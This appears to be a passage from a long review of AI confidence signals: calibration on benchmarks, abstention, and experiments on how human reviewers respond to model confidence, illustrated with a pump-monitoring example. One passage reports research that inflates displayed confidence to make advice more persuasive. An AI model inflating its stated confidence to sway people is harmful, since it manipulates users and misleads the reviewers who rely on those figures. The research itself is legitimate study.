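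Across the eight models, the rank correlation between model uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. A correlation of 1 means that both measures rank the images in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Combining the models helped only a little. On CIFAR-10H, all eight models agreed with each other on 93% of the images where people agreed and on 78% of those where people were divided.

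This was a test of ambiguity, or aleatoric uncertainty. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so a weak correlation does not show how confidence behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

When the models all agreed on an image that divided people, they were usually right, which also makes the result less alarming for accuracy. On CIFAR-10H, all eight models agreed on 5,044 such images and were wrong on only eight. With 51 people voting, one careless vote was enough to make an image count as divided. On FER+, the models were wrong on 103 of 1,195 such images. Singh and Pakrashi worry mainly that a confidence threshold would keep these ambiguous cases away from a reviewer, and their data support that. A 95% threshold let through 84% of the CIFAR-10H images, including many that people had disagreed about.

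### Language models that state their confidence

A language model can include a confidence figure in its answer. This figure may differ from the softmax probabilities that the model uses to choose each word.

Many developers test it on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The model gives an answer and a percentage. The leaderboard reports a calibration error similar to the ECE, except that it squares the gaps before averaging, so that large gaps count for more:

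√( Σₘ (nₘ / N) × (accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ)² )

On Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, which carries a notice from September 2026, the most accurate model got 54.8% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 39 points. A model that gave every answer 94% confidence and was right 55% of the time would have about the same error. The next two models had almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51 points. So models that are about equally accurate on hard questions can differ widely in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. The leaderboard lists no calibration error for Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of the newest models, which got 46.1% right.

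Calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam have fallen since the benchmark launched in early 2025, when errors above 80 were common. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists scores from May 2026, when the error was 51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 47 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 38 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Some of the improvement follows automatically from higher accuracy. If a model always gives 90% confidence, its calibration error falls from 80 to 35 points when its accuracy rises from 10% to 55%, even though its confidence is still the same for right and wrong answers.

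The way the questions were selected also makes models look overconfident. People could submit only questions that several leading models of the time had answered incorrectly, so the exam contains many questions that those models were likely to get confidently wrong. Some of the reference answers are also wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions, which found 16 with incorrect or unphysical reference answers. A model that answers such a question correctly with high confidence is scored as confidently wrong.

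Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three short handwritten exam answers about happiness to their authors, aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was formal and cautious, while the 45-year-old's was casual and mentioned hockey tickets. Formal style usually suggests an older writer, so it was a misleading cue here. Random guessing would get a third of the matches right.

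| Model, tested in July 2026 | Matches right | Average stated confidence | Correlation between confidence and being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

The first two columns of figures come from the basic version of the task, and the correlations combine four versions. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, and GPT-4o was already old when Lee included it for comparison.

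GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was almost exactly equal to its accuracy, but its confidence in any particular match had no detectable relation to whether that match was right. The pump model has the same problem. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, higher confidence went with more errors, so sending a reviewer only their less confident answers would tend to select the ones more likely to be right.

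The task was harder when the models had to estimate the 17-year-old's age without three options to choose from. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 never came within three years, and even Claude Fable 5 did so only 26% of the time. The multiple-choice results had overstated how much the models could infer from the text.

The study used only three texts on one topic, so it cannot show how often models make such errors. It also had no human comparison group, and people might have made the same mistake. The study calculated its correlations as if the three matches in a session were independent, although one wrong match forces at least one other. The study does show that a model can be far more confident than accurate when a case combines familiar features in an unusual way.

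### Declining to answer

A model can also abstain, or decline to answer. AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether models do this when a question has no proper answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) lists six reasons a question may be unanswerable: it may omit necessary information, concern something nobody knows, contain a false premise, ask for a subjective judgement, have several meanings, or have an answer that changed after training. The benchmark also includes answerable questions so that a model cannot do well by refusing everything.

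*PhantomBench* (2026) cites AbstentionBench's finding that training models to reason at length makes them worse at abstaining. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found that more reasoning did not reliably help with robot instructions either, perhaps because it lets a model think up a workaround for an instruction it should question. The study tested six models that take both images and text, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick, on 6,069 image-instruction pairs. On average, the models abstained in 41.3% of cases where the instruction mentioned an object that was not there, but in only 2.6% of cases where the instruction could refer to more than one object.

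These benchmarks only partly measure whether a model can detect the limits of its knowledge. AbstentionBench divides questions into answerable and unanswerable, and a question that has an answer counts as answerable even if it is too hard for the model. A model might therefore do well by detecting false premises and still be confidently wrong on an unfamiliar question. The scoring may also add some error. According to *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), a second language model judges whether each response is an abstention, and its instructions include the label for whether the first model should have abstained.

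### Easy questions with a small change

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 questions and three close variants of each, changing details such as names, order or layout. Each model answered every version six times.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. A stricter measure was the probability that a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, 16 answers in all. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single answers and 92.4% on the stricter measure, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4% and 73.7%. Some drop is inevitable with 16 chances to fail. The figures also overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions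 and variants that at least one earlier model got wrong.

The pattern of failures matters more for a reviewer, because a model can answer three versions of a question correctly and still fail a nearly identical fourth. When one of the top 12 models had trouble with a group of four versions, it was usually with only one of them. In one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which drew 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three versions together drew only 11.

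About 73% of wrong answers came from the model misreading images. In about 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked. For example, it might give the textbook solution to a well-known riddle even though the key condition had been changed. Among the language-model tests, this error is probably the closest parallel to a pump model that treats a leak as normal running.

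Most of the wrong answers expressed no doubt and offered no alternatives. Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of their wrong answers, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues did not count hedging in correct answers, so these figures cannot show whether it is a useful sign of error.

### How many errors each signal misses

A confidence threshold misses every error above it, so it is useful to compare how many of those errors other signals would catch and how many extra checks they would require. None of these studies tested all the signals on the same errors, but their published figures allow some rough estimates.

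| Signal | Inputs | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, checking the lowest 10% | Novel attacks and familiar traffic | At least 30% to 45% |
| Distance from training data, checking the strangest 10% | The same records | At least 39% and 49% on two tasks, unknown on two |
| Disagreement among eight models | Familiar face images that divided people | 17% |
| Disagreement among four answers from one model | Easy questions and variants | Up to 52% to 95%, depending on the model |
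| Stated confidence | Texts with misleading style | Unknown, but little or no useful signal in five of six models |

The first two rows use the results from Tao and Jiang. On UNSW, the best method in the table above found 328 errors, so at least that many existed. The least-confident-first policy found 225, so it missed at least 31%. The true share could be much higher, because nobody reviewed the remaining records in the simulation. The same calculation gives no minimum for the distance method's missed errors where that method found the most.

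The figure for the eight models comes from Singh and Pakrashi. Among the FER+ images that people disagreed about, most of the models were wrong on 600, and all eight gave the same wrong answer on 103 of those. A rule that sent every image the models disagreed on to a reviewer would have caught the other 497, but it would have sent 44% of the whole test set to review.

Kelly and colleagues report the chance that a model answers a question wrongly once and the chance that it does so four times. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that, after one wrong answer, three further attempts will also fail. This is about 95% for GPT-6.2 Astra (2.1 / 2.2) and about 71% for Claude Fable 5.2, and the lowest figure among the 18 models is 52%. Comparing a model's answers would miss at most these shares of its errors, because four wrong answers can differ from one another. The figures also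 include a few refusals and unfinished responses. Still, the most reliable model made mostly repeatable errors, so asking it again would rarely expose them.

Asking another company's model may not be much better. The spatial puzzle that 15 of 18 models failed is an extreme case. But *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people in published psychology experiments, also found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do badly on the same experiments. Disagreement between the two models is a good reason to look more closely, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right.

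These percentages cannot be used to rank the signals, because an unseen attack, an ambiguous face and a trick question are very different tests, but they are a reason to combine signals. PairAudit kept most of the confidence-based queue and used a second signal to fill the rest, so the queue still included many of the errors that low confidence was already good at finding.

### What artificial novelty can show

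Experimenters can count a model's mistakes on novel inputs by leaving a known category out of training, because they know which cases are novel and what the right answers are. In normal operation, confident errors may go unnoticed, so nobody can work out what share of them a warning caught.

The result depends on which category is left out. In the physics test, 87% of the least confident cases were errors, compared with 9% on UNSW. The proportion of novel cases matters too. In the X-IIoTID test, 35% of the records belonged to the unseen attack, but in another data set Tao and Jiang tried, only 1% did. There, PairAudit still corrected 59 more errors than the least-confident-first policy, but only 20 of those extra corrections were among the roughly 70 errors on unseen attacks.

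It is harder to show that an input is new to a large language model, because outsiders rarely know everything in the training data. Researchers can invent concepts that no text could have described. But as *PhantomBench* points out, it is unclear whether a model's behaviour on invented concepts predicts its behaviour on rare real ones.

Engineers at the waterworks could run their own small test by removing every overheating failure from the records, training the model only on failures with extra vibration, and then testing it on the overheating pumps. If it recommended "continue" with 97% confidence, they would know that training can leave a sensor reading unused when the model doesn't need it to identify the failures in its training data. If it recommended "stop", they would have some reassurance about overheating but still couldn't assume the model would detect a drop in pressure.

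## Experiments that show reviewers the model's confidence

An operator who sees 97% beside "continue" can accept the recommendation, inspect the pump or overrule the model. Several research teams have measured how a confidence display changes that choice. The experiments below all used ordinary cases or scripted advice. They show how people respond to confident errors, but none tested unfamiliar inputs.

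### Trust followed confidence, but decisions did not improve

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers made their own prediction first and then chose between it and the model's. Half of them also saw the model's confidence, shown as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. Zhang and colleagues checked that these figures matched the model's real accuracy. They drew equal numbers of cases from five levels of confidence, so the model was right on 75% of them. The workers' own predictions were right on 65%.

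Without a display of the model's confidence, workers chose the model's answer about equally often at every confidence level. With the display, they chose it much more often when confidence was above 80%, even if they had to hand the case to the model before seeing its prediction. Yet their final decisions were no more accurate with the display.

Zhang and colleagues think the reason is that the people and the model struggled with the same cases. A little algebra shows why that matters. When a question has two possible answers and the reviewer disagrees with the model, exactly one of them is right. Let D be the share of cases where they disagree, and q the chance that the model is right when they do. If a display makes the reviewer side with the model in an extra share s of the disagreements, accuracy changes by

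s × D × (2q − 1)

Workers rarely disagreed with the model on the confident cases (D was small), because those cases were easier for the workers too. When they disagreed on the unsure cases, the model was right about half the time (q was close to one half), so it hardly mattered whose answer the worker chose. For example, suppose a worker disagrees with the model on 30% of unsure cases, and the model is right in 55% of those disagreements. If the worker rejects the model's answer in half of the disagreements, accuracy on the unsure cases is only 1.5 points lower than if the worker had always followed the model.

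Some of the workers could see marital status, the most useful item in the records, while their version of the model was not given it. This advantage did not change how much the confidence display helped, perhaps because leaving out marital status lowered the model's accuracy by only about one point. The experiment was also small, with nine people in each of its eight conditions.

An operator at the waterworks may have the separate knowledge that the census workers lacked. Suppose the operator hears the seal hissing and wants to stop the pump. A display of 97% confidence is a reason to set that knowledge aside. But the model is wrong on all 30 faults, so q is zero, and every time the operator defers to it, a failing pump keeps running.

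*Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2025) found that showing the model's probability did improve accuracy on a similar income task with more than 100 people. The gain came mainly in cases where people were unsure and the model was confident. A confident error on a novel input may well look the same to reviewers, who would then defer to it too.

### When the label matches every answer

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a supposed AI, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The experimenters scripted the advice to be right on ten of the puzzles, which was still better than the roughly 26% that participants in an earlier pilot got right alone.

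On eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the advice, with high confidence for a right answer and low for a wrong one. The label was reversed on seven puzzles and medium on the other five. Accuracy rose between the first answer and the second by 20 points on the matched puzzles and by 2 points on the reversed ones.

Fregosi and colleagues also measured automation bias, the tendency to follow wrong advice. When people started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice, the ratio of giving up the right answer to keeping it was 0.14 on matched puzzles and 0.46 on mismatched ones. Wrong advice always had a low label on matched puzzles and a high label on mismatched ones, so these figures compare a low label with a high one. Rejecting right advice was more common. When people started with a wrong answer and then saw right advice, the ratio of rejecting it to accepting it was 0.53 with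 a high label and 5.96 with a low one.

The paper calls the matched labels "calibrated", but they meet a much stricter standard than calibration on average, because each label had to be right about its own case. Someone who had only such labels could accept all the "high" advice, reject all the "low" advice and never be misled. The pump model is calibrated on average, yet all 30 of its errors would belong with the mismatched puzzles. People achieved the 20-point gain with labels written by someone who knew the answers, so an engineer cannot use it to predict the effect of improving a model's average calibration.

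Everyone also saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap. One hint of this is that the automation-bias ratio was lowest, at 0.07, for wrong advice with a medium label, though people would presumably trust advice with a low label less.

The participants could barely tell which confidence labels to believe. On a four-point usefulness scale, they rated matched advice 2.21 and mismatched advice 2.09. The label made a bigger difference, as they rated advice labeled high confidence 2.48 and advice labeled low confidence 1.87.

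### Confidence that is too high on average

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested miscalibration in the more usual sense. They asked 126 people to name the city in a photograph, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People with the overconfident version followed wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% for people with the calibrated version. The advice improved their accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 11.9 with the calibrated version. Only 26% of them noticed that the AI was overconfident.

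In a second experiment, another 126 people learned during practice whether the AI's confidence was too high or too low, and got feedback on each answer. This time 74% of those working with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. This group followed wrong advice less often than the first group had, but it also rejected right advice more often, and its final accuracy did not improve significantly. A warning that the AI is overconfident applies to all its answers, so it doesn't help people pick out the wrong ones.

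Exaggerated confidence can also do some good. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, noticed that people left their answer unchanged about half the time after seeing advice, even though the advice was usually better than their own judgement. The "AI" was really the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated. The researchers trained a model of how people respond to advice and used it to find a more persuasive version of the confidence figure:

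shown confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αa + β)))

Here a is the log-odds, log(c / (1 − c)), of the original confidence c in the answer the AI favours. The number β raises every figure and α stretches the scale. If both were 1, a confidence of 60% would appear as 80%, and 97% as 99%.

People who saw exaggerated confidence figures became more accurate on nearly all of the four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and predicting income. The gains were largest for paintings and cities, where the advice was right 90% and 87% of the time. In a repeat of those two tasks in Britain, accuracy was 5.2 points higher with the exaggerated figures than with the original ones.

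This can work because, by the formula for disagreements, more deference helps whenever the model is right in most disagreements, as it probably was in these tasks. On a batch of novel inputs, q may be far below one half, and the same persuasion would then do harm. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is not currently suitable for practical use.

### Learning to reinterpret confidence

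People might cope with a biased confidence figure once they got used to it. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched a one-second animation of coloured dots. An AI then named the more common colour and gave its confidence, and the participant judged whether the AI was right. There were equal numbers of each colour, so the confidence figure was the only clue. Participants did this 50 times and learned the outcome immediately each time.

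One group worked with an overconfident AI, whose confidence was typically 88% when it was right and 50% when it was wrong. These people accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten. Another group's AI was more confident when it was wrong. That group's accuracy still rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of its members failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

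Li and Steyvers describe the learning with two equations. The first turns the stated confidence c into v, the chance of being right that the person believes:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w log(c / (1 − c))

The number b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is the weight they give to its confidence. After each round, both change in proportion to the person's surprise:

b → b + α (g − v)

w → w + α′ (g − v) log(c / (1 − c))

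Here g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α and α′ are learning rates. The average participant started with b at about 0.60 and w at about 0.69, so they interpreted a stated confidence of 97% as 95%.

Suppose an operator at the waterworks learns in this way. Each time the model reports 97% and the pump turns out to be healthy, g − v is positive, so b and w both rise. After hundreds of normal readings, the operator will trust 97% even more by the time the seal starts to leak. Their trust can start to fall only after they have accepted a wrong "continue" and discovered the error, which might take weeks if the seal fails slowly. Even then, they would trust every reading at 97% less, including the 970 normal ones.

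This kind of learning takes repetition and feedback, and reviewers have had neither when they see the first case of a new fault. Li and Steyvers expect such learning to be harder when people find out the outcome late or never.

In the dots experiment, the AI's confidence was also a useful guide to whether its answers were correct. An ideal observer who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of the answers correctly from confidence alone, even in the reversed version. The overconfident group only had to move their cut-off from 50% to about 75%. The pump's readings have no such cut-off, so the operator could not learn one with practice.

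### Should people review confident answers at all?

High confidence also affects how much effort people put into checking. In an experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026), about 1,500 people judged whether factual statements were true. They could search Google with one click, and they saw a calibrated estimate from GPT-4o of the chance that each statement was true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was 100% than when it was 50%.

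Even so, they did not follow confident estimates often enough. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people who saw it did worse than GPT-4o alone. Between those values they did better than GPT-4o alone, and they were 62% accurate when the estimate was 50%. The loss of effort seems to explain only a little of this. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the main cause was that people relied too much on their own impressions.

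They therefore propose a policy. Let x be the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement is true, and V(x) people's accuracy when they see that estimate. The AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If that probability is higher than V(x), the AI should decide. Otherwise, a person should. A second experiment compared this policy with others.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
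|---|---|
| People, without estimates | 68.9% |
| People, with every estimate | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o, on its own | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o on confident cases, people on the rest without estimates | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o on confident cases, people on the rest with estimates | 74.9% |

Almost all of the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the model. Showing people the estimates on their share made no detectable difference. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated what dividing the cases would achieve with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and web search. People would decide only 13.9% of the statements, and accuracy would be 86.7%, compared with 86.4% if the model decided everything.

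On ordinary data, this is a strong argument against having people review confident answers, because they overturn more right answers than wrong ones. But without that review, nobody looks at most of the remaining errors. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy would make about 133 errors in 1,000 statements. Since people get 62% to 69% of the statements they decide right, roughly 80 to 90 of those errors would be among the statements the model decided alone. Some of these would be mistakes in the database, which was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of 20 disagreements the researchers checked.

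At the waterworks, the policy would give all 1,000 readings to the model unless the operator could be right more than 97% of the time after seeing the model's confidence. The method allows other goals, so the engineers could weight a missed fault more heavily than a needless stop. But the policy uses only x to decide who handles a reading, so the operator would get either every reading or none, as with any confidence threshold.

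The policy also assumes that estimates are calibrated and that V(x), measured on past cases, still holds. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a designer can recalibrate the AI when the data shift slowly. But a new fault may appear suddenly, and engineers cannot recalibrate for it until they know what happened to some of the affected pumps. The policy makes this harder to find out because no reviewer looks at cases where the AI is confident. V(x) could also be misleading, since an operator might recognise a leaking seal at once, but an average over ordinary readings would not reflect that skill.

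### Numbers, words and marks

A confidence display does not need to be precise. In the fact-checking experiment, some people saw only one of three estimates, 24%, 57% or 81%, depending on the range GPT-4o's own figure fell in. Their accuracy was 72.5%, about the same as with exact figures. Fregosi and colleagues used words instead of percentages because people interpret the same percentage differently. Even researchers have treated 75% as high confidence in one study and medium in another.

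A long answer from a language model may be reliable in some parts and doubtful in others. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared uncertainty scores for the whole answer, for each step of the argument and for each word. The 192 participants, none of whom had medical jobs, saw eight hard medical questions, each with a language model's answer. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding whether to accept each answer.

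| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Doubtful words marked in red | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Marked words made people more likely to agree with the model, with no sign that this depended on whether it was right. In signal detection terms, sensitivity barely changed, with a d′ of about 0.9 without a display and 1.0 with marked words. The criterion rose from about 0.5 to 0.7, meaning people were less willing to reject an answer. One possible reason is that marking a few words in red makes the others look safe. The marks were based on the model's word probabilities, and a false sentence can consist entirely of probable words.

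Scores for each step, by contrast, made people less sure of their own answers, yet people did less to check them. They clicked on links in 32% of cases, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web in 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores to judge reliability and so felt less need for other sources. Checking less is a problem when the model is confidently wrong, because an outside source might reveal the error and the model's own scores would not. The three displays also differed in layout and in how the researchers calculated the scores, so the level of detail may not fully explain the results.

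### Colours that direct attention

The clearest benefit came from a display that showed people where to look. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to correct the boxes that a model had drawn around cars, cyclists and other objects in street photographs. Half of the participants saw the boxes coloured on a scale from blue, where the model was most certain of the box's position, to red, where it was least certain. The researchers scored each box by its overlap with the correct one, meaning the area the two share divided by the total area they cover.

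The model's boxes had an average overlap of 86.9%. Reviewers raised it to 88.3% without colours and 89.0% with them. The colours also cut the time per photograph from 26.7 to 24.8 seconds. The improvements were small and came mostly on the harder photographs, but they still matter because reviewers usually have to work more slowly to be more accurate.

Reviewers achieved this by correcting more of the red boxes and fewer of the blue ones, which works well as long as the blue boxes are right. The colours reflected aleatoric uncertainty, which is high when, for example, one car partly hides another. If the model misplaced a box because it had never seen that kind of vehicle, the box could easily be blue. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues warn that the colours may mislead reviewers when the data change, and that people may take a blue box as a sign that they don't need to check it.

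They recommend asking reviewers to check some of the low-uncertainty boxes anyway. The waterworks could do the same by having an operator inspect the pump at 50 of the 1,000 readings, chosen at random. The sample would have a nearly 80% chance of including at least one of the 30 faults, however confident the model was, but the operator would still have to recognise the fault.

### Sets of possible answers

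A model's output can also show uncertainty by listing several possible answers. Conformal prediction produces a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. In an example from Bellotti and Zhao, an ordinary model estimates a 75% chance that a patient has disease B, while a conformal set at the 95% level contains both B and D. The doctor can then order tests to tell the two diseases apart.

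To build such sets, engineers first put aside n cases with known answers that the model did not train on. They give the right answer in each case a strangeness score, which can be as simple as one minus the model's confidence in that answer. Then they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

as the cut-off, where ε is the error rate they will tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new case, the set contains every answer with a score no higher than the cut-off. With 99 cases and a tolerated error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th lowest score.

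The method guarantees that

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − ε

as long as the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, which means that all orderings of the cases are equally likely. The right answer's score in the new case then has an equal chance of taking any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls within the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, which simply produces larger sets. It is an average over cases, however, and not a promise about any particular patient.

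A new kind of fault breaks the guarantee because it is not exchangeable with the cases used to set the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off at the waterworks is 0.1. On a leaking seal, the right answer is "stop", but the model's confidence in it is only 3%, so "stop" scores 0.97 and is left out of the set. "Continue" scores 0.03, so the set contains only "continue", as it does for a healthy pump. Over all 1,000 readings, the sets would still contain the right answer 97% of the time, so an engineer checking them against a 95% target would not notice that they had missed every fault.

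When there are only two possible answers, a set built this way adds little to a confidence figure, because the model's confidence alone determines whether the set contains one answer, both or neither. Sets are more informative when there are many possible answers, as in diagnosis. But if a patient has a disease that is not on the model's list, no set can include it. The guarantee also doesn't cover what the reviewer does with the set. A doctor who sees B and D may choose the wrong one, and an operator who sees only "continue" has no more reason to inspect the pump than one who sees 97%.

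## Experiments that warn reviewers about the kind of case

Besides showing confidence, a display can warn that a case is unusual or show the model's record on similar cases, and researchers have tested both. The experiments on warnings mostly used inputs that were unlike the training data. The main experiments on the model's record used ordinary data, so they tested how reviewers handle errors, including some confident ones, but not how they handle unfamiliar inputs.

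### Unfamiliar cases without a warning

Reviewers need a warning only if they don't notice unfamiliar cases themselves. In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) studied how people rely on a model under covariate shift, when the inputs change but the relation between inputs and right answers stays the same. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* that people in that study relied on the model more for novel inputs than for familiar ones, even though the model did worse on the novel ones.

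Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, got mixed results on three tasks. They created novel inputs by splitting each data set on one attribute. The first model predicted which defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. It was trained on defendants aged 25 or over and then tested on younger ones. The second predicted reoffending within two years, with the split at age 26. The third predicted a person's profession from five options. It was trained on online biographies of at least 281 characters and tested on shorter ones.

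For each task, 1,296 online workers each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. Half saw the AI's prediction for every case, but the display did not mark which cases were unfamiliar. The table compares the AI's accuracy with that of people who had no help.

| Task | AI, familiar | AI, unfamiliar | People alone, familiar | People alone, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
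| Reoffending | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

On the two tasks about defendants, people agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often when the case was unfamiliar. On the profession task they did not, and their overall agreement with the AI was higher on unfamiliar biographies. People with AI help never did significantly better than the AI alone. They came closer to matching it on unfamiliar cases, but partly because the AI did worse on those cases.

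These cases were new to the model but may not have looked strange to the people judging them. A 23-year-old defendant seems unusual only to someone who knows that the training data included no defendants under 25. People even found short biographies easier than long ones. A reviewer's sense that a case is odd may therefore be a poor guide to whether it differs from the training data.

Some participants could change details of a case and watch the prediction change, which might have helped them find the model's weak spots. They rated the help as more useful on the tasks about defendants, but their accuracy did not improve. They were also more likely to fixate on age and race.

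### Correcting ordinary and unusual cases by the same amount

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tested direct warnings in *Warnings and Endorsements*. Participants saw an AI's numerical prediction and could adjust it rather than having to accept or reject it outright. Some cases resembled the training data (inliers) and others did not (outliers).

The researchers describe the task as correcting a bias:

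final prediction = AI's prediction + person's adjustment

If the AI's error is larger on outliers, the ideal adjustment is larger too. The researchers expected people's adjustments to be too similar for outliers and other cases, which they call naïve adjusting.

For example, suppose a model predicts how many days a pump can run before its next service. It overestimates by 2 days on ordinary pumps and by 20 on unusual ones. An engineer who has noticed that the model overestimates might subtract 8 days every time. The predictions would then be 6 days too low for ordinary pumps, which is worse than before, and still 12 days too high for unusual ones.

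In the first experiment, participants who saw a mixture of inliers and outliers ended up 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than participants who saw only one kind. People did much better when every case needed a similar correction, so much of the difficulty was telling the two kinds apart.

In the second experiment, some participants saw a warning when the values in a case were outliers, some saw an endorsement when they were inliers, and some saw both messages.

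| Message | Reduction in distance from the best prediction |
|---|---|
| Warning on outliers | 35% |
| Endorsement on inliers | 28% |
| Both | 49% |

The endorsement helped almost as much as the warning, which makes sense if people also over-correct ordinary cases. Together, the messages solved only part of the problem. If the same reductions applied to the gap in the first experiment, people would still be 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than those who saw only one kind of case. In a third experiment, the messages also worked with "fringeliers", cases with values just outside the range of the training data.

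This is the most direct evidence that warning people about novelty helps them, but the task differed from the operator's in important ways. An engineer who adjusts a prediction by half the right amount still improves it, while an operator must either stop the pump or let it run. The results also don't show what share of confident errors people would reject.

The warning depended on the values in the case itself, which could be an advantage at the waterworks. A simple range check would flag the leaking pump at 3.5 bar, even though the model's embedding leaves pressure out. But the same check would miss a fault that appeared only as an unusual combination of ordinary values. The operator would then see "this case is ordinary" beside a confident error, which would be worse than seeing no message.

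### Showing novelty as a score or a colour

A display can also use a scale to show how unusual a case is. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, did this for health apps, where users may submit a badly lit photograph or the wrong kind of recording.

They first tested three existing models on data from other sources. A skin model was right on 92% of familiar images but 74% of those in an earlier collection. When they gave it photographs of faces, it classified every one as a vascular lesion. A lung-sound model fell from 78.5% to 2.1% on recordings from a different stethoscope.

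The researchers then used novelty scores to detect such inputs. One method measures how far an input's internal features lie from the centre of the nearest class, allowing for how widely that class normally varies:

distance² = (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

Here f(x) is the list of features, μ is the average for the class, and Σ describes the spread. The best methods detected novel data with over 95% accuracy in most tests.

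Park and colleagues converted the novelty score into a "confidence score" for users. In their user study, it helped people trust results with a high score and disregard those with a low one. Participants also said they were more willing to make medical decisions with the score than without it. This is encouraging, but people can become more willing to act on a result without getting better at judging whether it is right.

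The label could also mislead people, because most would read "confidence" as the chance that the diagnosis is right. The lung-sound model was wrong on more than a fifth of familiar recordings, so someone who trusted it whenever the input looked familiar would often accept a wrong diagnosis.

Any such score also needs a threshold for warnings. Two of the methods Park and colleagues tested set the threshold so that about 5% of familiar inputs exceed it. If a detector at the waterworks did the same and caught all 30 faults, it would also raise about 49 false alarms on the 970 normal readings. The operator would inspect about 79 pumps to find 30 faults, which may well be worthwhile. If the batch had only one fault, the same detector would raise about 50 false alarms, and the operator might start to ignore the alarms.

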